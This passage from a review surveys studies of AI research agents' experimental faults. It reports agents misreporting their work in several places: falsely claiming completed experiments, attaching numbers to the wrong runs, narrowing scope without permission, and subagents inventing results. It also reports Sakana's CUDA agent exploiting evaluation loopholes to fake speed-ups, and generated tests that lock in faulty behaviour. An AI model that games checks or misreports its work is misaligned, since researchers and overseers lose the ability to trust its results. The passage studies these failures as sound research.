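With 5,000 items and up to 50 attempts, the limit is about 2.4 points for the first model. By the seventh improvement, there are about 14 million possible lists, but the limit rises only to 4.7 points because it depends on the logarithm of *N*.

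The result changed when Bertran, Roth and Wu let the agents read the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. The researchers made both changes at once, so their comparison does not show how much each contributed.

### What a reader can detect

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could find the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 research projects, half of them with the fault, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge them. In one condition it saw only the paper, and in the other it also saw the logs and the code.

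| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the papers alone were almost useless.

The 74% figure has weaknesses. Leakage and metric misuse were so rare that Luo and colleagues inserted them into projects by hand, which may have made them easier to spot. The published instructions for detecting selection by test score end with a question about data leakage instead, which could explain why that fault had the lowest accuracy. Even with logs and code, the auditor flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a fault, only about 22% of the flagged projects would have one.

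The evidence is often unavailable. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 repositories produced by automated research agents and could not verify 92 of them, usually because a dataset or trained model was missing.

### Four attempts to write a paper

The experiments by Luo and colleagues isolate one fault at a time. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports on agents' attempts at four complete research projects, three of which failed. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled stages such as forming hypotheses, planning and evaluating results. Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ran the experiments and wrote the paper.

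One of these, on teaching programs to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi, never reached a proper test. The model wrote a simplified skeleton of the program and kept returning to an outdated software library.

Another project combined two existing methods to plan ahead in an unpredictable world. When training was too slow, Claude Code dropped the tree search that was central to the idea and used a simpler method instead. It then tested the new method on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the player must avoid holes. The new method and the baseline both had a catastrophe rate of 0.0. The game was too easy for a safer method to show its advantage, so this result was about equally likely whether or not the new method was safer. The agents also ran the experiment with only one seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.

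The third failure involved a new way to train Dreamer, an established system that learns a model of its environment. Claude Code rewrote the original Dreamer as a baseline but fed it zeros in place of the rewards it was supposed to learn from. The baseline scored 95% below established results, but the comparison went ahead anyway. Beating this broken baseline would not be evidence that the new method worked. Checking the baseline against published scores would have revealed the problem before the main experiment.

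The agent that evaluated the results wrote that the experiment "failed to create the necessary conditions for a valid test". It also recognised that the FrozenLake experiment had not tested its hypothesis. So the agents could sometimes recognise a bad test afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they designed it. Trehan and Chopra report that in other cases agents declared success despite obvious failures when the evaluating agent relied on the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs.

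The fourth project succeeded after its hypothesis failed. The hypothesis was that jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, could be detected by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the meaning of the answers varied. The method missed 85% to 98% of the jailbreaks. The agents then changed their research question to why the method had failed. They found that well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words every time, so the detector classifies the conversation as harmless.

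The revised hypotheses partly described results the agents already had. But they also predicted that the method would fail on a second benchmark and do worse on a larger model, and either prediction could have been wrong. By Popper's standard, revising a refuted hypothesis in this way is legitimate.

The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Its reviewers were three AI systems and one human, who described it as technically sound but limited in scope. The agents had not flagged degenerate outputs in this project until a person stepped in, and people also toned down the draft's claims. The study made only one attempt at each of four ideas, so it can show that these faults occur but not how often.

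### Baselines, ablations and seeds in 2026

An ablation removes one component of a method to see what it contributes, like the control run without the training trick. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) asked language models to propose ablations for published methods. The best system named 45% of those in the original papers, fewer than people did. This score measures agreement with the papers, so a sensible ablation that they did not include would not count.

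In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the experiments agents actually run. Three agents each wrote 39 computer science papers, and the researchers compared these papers with the code and results. They called a paper underpowered if its experiments were too limited, such as using a single seed or one small dataset where readers would expect several. They also counted papers whose experiments departed from the plan, for example by leaving out a baseline or ablation.

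| Agent | Underpowered | Departed from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 26% | 18% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 41% | 21% |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5 | 82% | 33% |

All three agents tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their papers mentioned newer ones. Some papers also contained fabricated results.

The first column covers several kinds of limitation, including those of papers openly presented as pilot studies, so it does not show the share of single-seed experiments. When Zhang and colleagues gave Codex eight faster processors instead of one for some of the topics, its average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10.

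Differences between random seeds can make a new method look better when it has no effect. Suppose a method's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a new method has no effect, comparing one run of it with one run of the baseline will still show a gain of at least 1 point about 24% of the time. With five runs of each, the average gain will be that large only about 6% of the time.

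Small experiments can also produce misleading negative results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions, with six days and thousands of dollars for each. The agents rejected their hypotheses after testing them on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated, and presented these results as substantive findings. They left more than half their budget for model calls unspent, so lack of money does not explain the weak tests. GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same failures on one of the questions.

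There is less evidence on whether agents tune baselines fairly. Nobody appears to have measured how agents divide their tuning effort between a new method and its baseline when they are free to choose. Some scaffolds restrict that choice. The instructions in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, forbid agents to tune the baseline or run it with several seeds, so that the computing time goes to new ideas. An agent that follows these instructions may produce an unfair comparison even if it understands what a fair one requires.

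A comparison can still be fair when the methods are run unequal numbers of times. *Into the Unknown* (2026) criticises an agent for departing from the required protocol by running a baseline only once and each method that involved chance ten times. But the baseline gives the same result every time, so repeating it would have added no information.

A scaffold can also enforce good practice. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes one that first measures how much the baseline's score varies between seeds. It then reruns the best candidates on new seeds and removes the agent's changes one at a time to see which ones matter. These steps address lucky seeds, selection by score and missing ablations, whether or not the agent understands why the steps are needed.

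Reviewers can correct some faults after a paper is drafted. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reproduced the numbers in all five first drafts but found that the agents had interpreted them badly. One abstract opened with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. The agents adopted all 40 of the reviewer's findings at least in part. In another of the drafts, they withdrew the claim that the component under study had caused the improvement. Nobody reviewed the final versions, so it is unclear how well the revisions worked.

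### The same faults in human papers

Human researchers make these mistakes too. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites research that documented data leakage in 17 scientific fields. It also cites an earlier study of reinforcement learning papers that did not report how much their results varied with seeds and settings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that many apparent improvements shrink or disappear against a properly tuned baseline, as happened with the optimizers that researchers had compared with a poorly tuned AdamW.

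According to Bertran, Roth and Wu, studies with newly collected test sets found that most of the improvements on public benchmarks were real, even though people had reused the same benchmarks for years. This reuse does cause the same selection bias as in the example of the twenty methods, but in ordinary research the bias is usually small compared with the differences between good and bad methods.

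The available studies do not show whether agents commit these faults more often than people. Luo and colleagues tested only AI systems. Zhang and colleagues included human papers in one comparison. An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 and human conference submissions 5.42. When the reviewers could also inspect the code and results, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85, but the human papers did not get this second review. A fair comparison would apply the same audit to the code and logs of human projects, including unreported experiments.

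## Checks that cannot fail

Many agents finish a piece of work by checking their own code or result, a step they call validation. Such a check gives no evidence that the result is right if it would have passed even with a wrong one. Someone can test the check by running it on a result they know is wrong and seeing whether it fails.

Agents can produce an empty check by copying the expected value from the output they are testing. Suppose an agent writes a function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit but forgets to add 32. It runs the function on 100 °C, gets 180 °F, and writes a test that expects 180 °F. The test passes, although the correct answer is 212 °F.

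Evaluating a model on data used to develop it can also produce a high score whether or not the model has learned anything that applies to new data. If an agent labels 1,000 pictures by tossing a coin and trains a model large enough to memorise them, the model can score 100% on those pictures, even though the labels are unrelated to what the pictures show. On new pictures labelled the same way, it would score about 50%. Test data that leak into the training set cause a milder version of this problem.

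A simulation can also build in the hypothesis it is meant to test. An agent with no data on whether tutoring raises marks might simulate 500 pupils, add five marks for everyone with a tutor, and report that tutored pupils scored about five marks higher. This shows that the analysis can recover an effect of that size but provides no evidence about tutoring. A second simulation without the extra marks would at least check whether the analysis reports an effect when there is none.

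Finally, a metric may reward doing nothing. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. The first scoring program for the simulated organisms had this fault.

### A faulty median function

Suppose an agent needs a function for the median, the middle value of a sorted list. If the list has an even number of values, the median is the average of the two in the middle. The agent writes:

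```
def median(values):
    s = sorted(values)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

Python counts positions from zero, so the function returns the third smallest of four values. The agent runs it on 1, 2, 3, 10, gets 3, and writes a test that expects 3. The test passes, as it would with any other error in the function, because the expected value came from the function itself.

One remedy is to derive the expected value from the definition of the median, without running the function. That value is (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5. A test that expects 2.5 fails, and the failure leads the agent to the error in the function.

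The expected value can also come from a written requirement. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five language models wrote expected results for ten real bugs from a description of the requirement, without seeing the code. Their results agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. The study is small and its models are old, but the method does not depend on those models. The expected value can also come from a second program that does the same job. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) mentions a tool that runs the same tests on two related software libraries and sends a person the failures that occur in only one of them. This works less well if one agent wrote both programs, since it may have made the same mistake in both.

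The other remedy is mutation testing, which means breaking the code on purpose and seeing whether any test fails. Each broken version is a mutant. By the definition in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026), a test catches a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant, and

mutation score = mutants caught / mutants created.

Suppose the agent has corrected its function so that it averages the two middle values of a list with an even number of items. The table shows three mutants of the corrected function and two tests that both expect 2.5.

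| Change to the corrected function | Result for 1, 2, 3, 10 | First test | Result for 10, 1, 3, 2 | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 | passes | 2.5 | passes |
| returns the upper middle value of an even list | 3 | fails | 3 | fails |
| does not sort the list | 2.5 | passes | 2 | fails |
| returns the smallest value of an odd list | 2.5 | passes | 2.5 | passes |

The first test catches only one of the three mutants, because its list is already in order and has an even length. Adding the second test brings the total to two. Catching the last mutant requires a list of odd length, such as 5, 1, 3, where the median is 3 but the mutant returns 1.

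The first test runs the line that sorts the list, so that line counts as covered even though the test does not check the sorting. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) also finds that high coverage does not guarantee a high mutation score. It cites evidence that the mutation score is a useful guide to how well tests detect real faults. A perfect score is not always possible, because some changes, such as using a different sorting method, do not affect the result.

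Mutation testing cannot show that the expected value is right. Suppose someone changes the original, faulty function to return the second smallest value. It now returns 2, so the test that expects 3 fails and counts as catching a mutant. The same test fails when someone corrects the function, so the correction looks like a new fault. The agent therefore needs both remedies.

### How many faults do agents' tests catch?

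Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often a model's tests treat faulty behavior as correct. They inserted small faults into 145 past changes to the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the libraries' own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version.

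Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and so revealed the fault. The rest gave the same result on both versions. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling the function normally raised an error, and the model wrote a test that passed only if that error occurred.

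The procedure explains much of this result. The model had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the code it was given, because existing tools accept only passing tests. A test that reveals a fault has to fail on the faulty code, so these tools would repair or discard it. Charoosaei and colleagues found the few revealing tests only because they kept those that still failed after the last turn. The system in *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) instead keeps a failing test if it judges the test valid. Its developers examined 167 such tests by hand and confirmed real bugs.

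When newer models repair code correctly, the tests they add catch many of the faults later inserted into it. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from real Python projects. They inserted 1,962 faults into code that agents had successfully repaired. The agents' added tests caught 68.1% of these faults, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's tests. The agents' tests also caught 22.7% of the faults that the benchmark's tests missed.

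The existing tests are a weak baseline because they predate the repair. More importantly, the study covers only tasks the agents solved. If the code is correct, even an expected value copied from its output is correct. The 68.1% therefore shows that the tests can detect later faults, but not that the agents would have noticed faults in their own code.

An agent that fixes a bug can check its new test against the old code, which still contains the bug. If the test fails before the repair and passes afterwards, it can detect that bug. Goel and colleagues found this sequence in only 8.7% of the patches with new or changed tests. In 52% of these patches, the agent wrote all the tests it kept after the last necessary change to the code. Those tests may still be good, but most of these agents never saw them fail on the bug.

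*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which agents write all the tests for a program from a description of what it should do. It uses 165 open-source programs with an average of 74 mutants each. In a separate task, the agents build the programs from the same descriptions.

| Model | Mutants its tests caught | Its tests that pass on the correct program | Reference tests passed by the program it built |
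|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The better agents understood the descriptions well enough to build mostly correct programs, yet their tests missed about half or more of the mutants. Unclear descriptions were not the main problem, because letting GPT-5.6 Sol run the correct program while it wrote its tests raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The tests often left out relevant cases, such as a command that receives two files instead of one. Other tests checked too little. For example, Claude Opus 5 tested only that a script was long and mentioned some commands, so it missed a mutant that produced a script for the wrong command shell.

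These scores may understate how well the tests would catch ordinary bugs. Egashira and colleagues designed each mutant to break a single requirement, and for 73% of the mutants, only one test in the reference collection catches the error. The collection catches every mutant because the researchers dropped any that its intended test missed, so its perfect score is not a human baseline.

Nobody appears to have given the same test-writing task to models from 2025 and from late 2026, so it is hard to say how much newer models have improved. On TestSuiteBench, the two strongest models clearly outscored the others, and more reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 31.3% to 46.5%. Claude Opus 5 also tried to create its own mutants without being told to. This is some of the best evidence that an agent understands what a test is for, but Opus 5 did it for only 33 of the 165 programs.

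Some test files that agents write contain few checks. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined test files by five models from 2025. All five models wrote more statements that print a value than statements that check one. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 print statements and 5 checks on tasks that it solved. A print statement does not fail when the value is wrong, though an agent that reads the output may notice the error.

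In the same study, asking for more tests did not help. GPT-5.2 solved 359 of 500 tasks both with its usual instructions and when told to write new tests. When told not to write any tests, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks, which could be due to chance.

Reading the tests is a poor way to judge them. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) classified 85% of the checks in agents' tests and 88% of those in people's tests as strong, and found that agents tried a wider variety of unusual inputs. But their classification counts any comparison with an exact value as strong, so the test that expects 3 from the faulty median function would count as strong too.

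### When recorded output is a useful test

A test that records code's current behaviour is a reasonable way to check a different claim, namely that later changes have not altered that behaviour. Programmers call this regression testing. For example, an agent can save the results of working analysis code before reorganising it, then check that the new version reproduces them. If the results differ, the agent has changed something it meant to leave alone.

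Someone may later mistake the recorded value for the intended one. Charoosaei and colleagues tracked the tests that had locked in a fault as the libraries changed. At the end, 83% to 91% of these tests still locked in a fault, and tests written by the libraries' developers had exposed only 6% to 36% of the faults. A person can prevent this by checking the expected values once, before accepting the tests.

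### Breaking the data instead of the code

A whole data analysis also tests nothing if the agent would have answered yes whatever the data contained. Rewolinski and colleagues checked for this with their shuffled datasets, in which no real relationship between the columns remained. A sound agent should answer no on these datasets, apart from an occasional false positive.

The only agent in the study, GPT-5.2-Codex, answered each of the eleven questions on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), 100 times with the real data and 100 times with shuffled data. Every run also included a change that should not matter, such as irrelevant extra columns. With the shuffled data, the agent's average answer to every question was no, with scores between 7 and 32. It still answered with a strong yes in some runs, but the paper does not report how often.

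An affirmative conclusion had to pass two checks. The average score on the real data had to be significantly above 50, and the scores on real and shuffled data had to overlap by less than 0.2, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical distributions. Five of the eleven datasets passed both. These are some of the results:

| Question | Mean score, shuffled data | Mean score, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
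|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | both |
| Do schools with fewer pupils per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | only the first |
| Do people take hurricanes with feminine names less seriously? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | neither |

In those five datasets, the agent mostly answered no to the real data too, so failing both checks does not mean that it made a mistake. Relying on one run is risky, though, because at least one run on every dataset gave a yes.

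In one run on shuffled data, the agent was asked whether age, sex and help from another chimpanzee affect how fast chimpanzees crack nuts. In one statistical model, males appeared half as fast as females (p = 0.012), but age and help had no significant effect. In a second model, no effect was significant. The agent answered 60, which it called "a weak yes". But it had run at least six tests, and multiplying the p-value by six to correct for this gives 0.072, which is not significant. In another run, on whether having children reduces affairs, the agent found p-values of 0.78 and 0.87 and answered 80, apparently because it read high p-values as strong evidence.

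Rewolinski and colleagues also tested their own checks on simulated outcomes in which the other columns explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation. At 0%, every dataset failed both checks, as it should. The simulation of tutored pupils had no such control.

Having a second agent review an analysis was a poor substitute for rerunning it. The second agent read each finished analysis and estimated how many of 100 reruns would give a higher score. Its estimates correlated with the actual share at 0.34 on real data and only 0.18 on shuffled data.

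However, shuffling removes misleading relationships as well as real ones. If schools with fewer pupils per teacher also have richer pupils, shuffling removes the link between class size and test results whether class size or wealth caused it. Passing both checks shows that the agent responded to something in the data, but a confound could still explain the result.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

An evaluation can also accept bad results because the program under test bypasses it. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The company reported that the kernels were up to 381 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. In their technical report, Lange and colleagues (2025) called the archive of kernels a "verified" dataset.

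The archive was public. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that after a Twitter user looked at some of the kernels, it emerged that the system had cheated the evaluation. Some kernels exploited loopholes in the evaluation code, so they passed as correct and appeared much faster than they were.

Other results from the same month also gave reason for doubt. In METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), a similar agent made code run about 1.8 times as fast with one model, and twice as fast when the best result was taken from several models. These are overall figures, so a single operation could still have gained much more, but a gain of several hundred times would be surprising.

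Sakana apologised and, in a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, wrote that it had closed many of the loopholes and was revising its paper and results. Its chief executive, David Ha, gave a preliminary estimate of gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report. That is 1.1 to 2 times as fast, which fits METR's results.

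People designed the evaluation, so the case is weak evidence about whether language models understand testing. But it shows why researchers should run deliberately wrong kernels through such an evaluation before trusting it. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) later introduced a stricter benchmark and gave examples of kernels that passed the old one with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

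Researchers can still use Sakana's archive if they screen it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares new kernels with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers started with the fastest Sakana kernel listed as correct. If it gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and checked the next fastest, until one passed or none were left.

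## Whole research projects judged by experts

In a complete research project, an agent chooses the experiments, runs them, checks them and writes the paper. An expert may therefore reject the paper even when the agent understood what a test requires. In the training trick example, an agent may plan a control run of equal length and never run it, or train the control for half as long and write that the lengths were equal. Both papers deserve rejection, as does one by an agent that didn't know it needed a control run of equal length.

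### Fifteen questions from working scientists

*Into the Unknown* (October 2026) is a benchmark from a team at Carnegie Mellon University and several US national laboratories. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to those laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published them. In some, the agent has to find a better method. In about half, it has to answer an open question, such as how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The agent then has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

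The scientists also stated what a successful paper would have to show. Claude Opus 5 turned their statements into instructions and grading criteria, and the scientists then made 112 edits. In one draft, for example, the goal was improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The edited version defines the best outcome as matching the baselines' accuracy with at most half the measurements on at least four of the five. The agents received all these conditions in advance.

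GPT-6 Astra, a language model, then graded each submission four times against criteria the experts had set, with access to the paper, code and logs. It checked whether the work was honest and complete and whether it met the scientist's standard. A submission had to pass every item.

Nine agents produced 135 papers. Of these, 114 failed the integrity review, only one was complete, and none met the scientist's standard.

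| Agent | Passed the integrity review (of 15) | Falsely claimed completed work (of 15) | Integrity items passed | Other items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 4 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 9 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 9 | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 11 | 60% | 67% |
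| Kimi K3 | 0 | 12 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 54% | 44% |

The most common integrity defect was a mismatch between the paper and the code, which affected 90 papers. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work the agent had not done. Agents used held-out data during development in 23 cases. Only two papers presented hard-coded numbers as computed results.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the published judgments and found that many of the integrity failures in the 68 papers were discrepancies of degree rather than wholly invented experiments. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

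The integrity verdicts also depend on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra passed 6. Some of the papers GPT-6 Astra graded were its own, but favouritism is unlikely to explain its lead, because Claude also found the fewest integrity faults in papers by OpenAI's models. The scientists read some of the papers and agreed with the automated verdict in all 41 judgments about whether a paper had met its goal. However, if they rejected nearly everything, a judge that rejected every paper would have agreed with them nearly as often. They answered questions about scientific quality, so they did not check the figure of 114.

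### From the claim to the log

In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernels, a type of mathematical function, at two settings. Its program for launching the experiments included these families at only one setting. Claude then wrote a second program to check that every run had finished, but this program took its list of expected runs from the launcher instead of the plan. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs were missing. Like the median test that expected 3, the check had copied the error and so could not detect it. Claude knew which experiments it needed, but it failed to run four of them and didn't notice.

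The team read the traces of 64 randomly chosen submissions, including work by all nine agents, and found similar leniency in 58. In 34, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote about the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

Writing up a shortfall is sometimes the right thing to do. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method for modelling the forces between atoms that beat the baseline in one comparison but lost when fitted to the full dataset. It also missed its target for efficient use of data and did worse on all three additional materials. After many attempts to improve the method, Sol wrote a paper reporting these results. The team counts this as giving up too early, but the work still tested the method, because the results could count against it and Sol reported them when they did. Across all projects, 83 submissions missed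 a scientific target. Nobody had completed these projects before, so nobody knows whether all the targets are achievable.

The judge in *Into the Unknown* compares the agent's paper with the logs, so the study can distinguish misreporting from honest failure. It is weaker evidence of whether agents know which test they need, because the instructions listed many of the requirements.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that most unsupported numbers are real results attached to the wrong experiment rather than inventions. They traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of the 53 without proper support, 47 appeared in the agent's files for a different experiment, run or measure, and six did not appear at all. One paper reported a fidelity (closeness to the correct quantum state) of 0.9992 for its new method, but in the files that value belongs to the baseline.

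The 47 out of 53 is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. The files contain so many numbers that when the researchers altered the reported values, 88% of the altered values also appeared somewhere in the files. An invented number would therefore turn up nearly as often as a misattributed one (a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1). In one of their examples, the only match for a reported overhead factor of 1.57 was a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds. The fidelity example is more convincing because the matching number measures the same quantity in a closely related run.

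### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents rejected hypotheses after small tests, gave them research questions from two papers that were not yet public. Researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits and separate credits for renting processors. An agent's paper on the personas that language models adopt scored 2 out of 6, a "reject". Another, on detecting when a model for tables receives unfamiliar kinds of data, scored 1, a "strong reject".

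The agent working on the detector tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about this negative result. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called the argument "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Each failure is evidence against only the approach tried, so another approach might still work.

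The small tests also made each rejection weak. Suppose an experiment would detect a real effect only 30% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A negative result then has a probability of 0.70 if the effect is real and 0.95 if it is not, so it lowers a 50% probability that the effect is real to

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 42%.

If the experiment would detect a real effect 90% of the time, the same negative result lowers the probability that the hypothesis is true to about 10%. An agent that drops its best idea after a weak test may discard a true hypothesis.

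The agent working on personas made the opposite mistake at first. It had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but after some positive results from one, it stopped exploring within five hours and ignored the other two. After an AI reviewer gave its draft 3 out of 10, the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer asked for. It also gave a rival method the same amount of training as its own, which overturned the paper's main claim. So the agent could run a discriminating test and accept a result that contradicted its own claim, but it did so only after a reviewer had rejected its draft.

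A copy of the model reviewed the drafts about fifteen times, seeing only the written paper each time, and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, such as that the persona traits were "hand-picked" and that the failure of six statistics does not rule out that others would work. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and less by changing the experiments. As in the four paper-writing attempts of 2025, the models could recognise a bad test once it was finished.

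Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Subagents, which the main agent starts for smaller tasks, gave false or invented results five times, and the main agent caught all five. The study therefore shows that the agents knew about a flaw and did not redesign the experiment. It cannot show whether they knew about the flaw when they first designed the experiment, because the criticism came later. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them to write up a weak negative result instead of admitting that they had no answer.

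When the team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent recorded its hypotheses in advance, reported a negative result and found a dataset with real shifts, whereas Claude had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, so little remained for a large test of the best one.

### Which faults concern testing?

Two projects are too few to show how common a fault is. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted faults in 800 runs. Their benchmark, AutoResearchEval, has 100 tasks based on published papers. Each task gives the agent the findings of earlier research and what remained unexplained, but not how the paper resolved it. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task once.

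Experts read complete runs and sorted the faults they saw into 45 patterns. A judging agent with access to the code and logs then labelled all 800 runs. The team compared its labels with the experts' on 50 runs. The experts agreed with 85% of the faults it reported, and it found 81% of the faults they had marked. These are the patterns most relevant to testing:

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
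| The agent found a serious flaw and did not fix it | 82.5% |
| It exaggerated its findings or concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| Its conclusion did not follow from its results | 77.5% |
| Its code did not match the method it described | 72.1% |
| It validated its result circularly or relied on a shortcut | 69.0% |
| Its metric did not measure what it wanted to know | 68.1% |
| It noted contrary evidence but ignored it in the conclusion | 60.8% |
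| Its experiment did not test its hypothesis | 52.5% |
| It made its hypothesis impossible to refute | 44.6% |

One agent compared a simple model with a neural network baseline for forecasting how much heating and cooling buildings need. Its abstract opened by reporting that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the network had learned so little that it did only slightly better than always predicting the average. In its review section, the agent wrote that the baseline was almost certainly broken and the main finding "uninterpretable". Yet it didn't retrain the network or add a forecast that repeats the last value, either of which would have given a usable comparison.

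In another forecasting task, a simple model had an error of about 6% and a neural network about 49%. The agent had given recent values of the target only to the simple model. It noted this in a code comment, and later found that the value from one hour earlier was the most useful input. The comparison therefore mostly measured the benefit of having that input.

A third agent hypothesized that research combining three topics was an emerging field. It said it would give up this hypothesis only if more than half of the papers already combined all three topics and had a stable common core. Its search terms were so narrow that only 0.67% of the papers combined all three. The agent had named a falsifying result, as models do when a form requires one, but it could not have obtained that result from these data.

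The patterns distinguish the three faults better than a single verdict does. An agent that writes down a flaw and leaves it in place knows about it, and an agent whose paper contradicts its code has misreported its work. An experiment that does not test its hypothesis is harder to interpret, because the agent may have misunderstood the problem or taken a shortcut. At least 35% of the runs contain both such an experiment and an acknowledged but unrepaired flaw (52.5% + 82.5% − 100%). But the acknowledged flaw could be a different one, so this does not show how many agents knew that their experiment did not test the hypothesis.

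Some of the frequencies probably overstate the problem. Every agent had to review its own report on a form with a field for the weakest point, which encourages an agent to name a flaw even when it has no time left to fix it. Human authors also publish papers with limitations they know about. In the example given for a poor metric, the judge faulted an agent for measuring differences in how firms adopt digital technology when the original paper measured prediction error. The agent had not seen the original paper's results, so it may have chosen a different question rather than a poor metric.

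Fei and colleagues say most of the faults arise because the models do not check and revise their own work, and they attribute this weakness to the models rather than the scaffolds. The same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold, but six of the eight used Claude Code and no model ran in two scaffolds, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether a better scaffold would help.

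### Strict criteria, short runs and missing human papers

Requiring a perfect score makes failure likely even for fairly careful work. *Into the Unknown* has about 18 integrity items per submission. If a paper passes each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, its chance of passing all of them is

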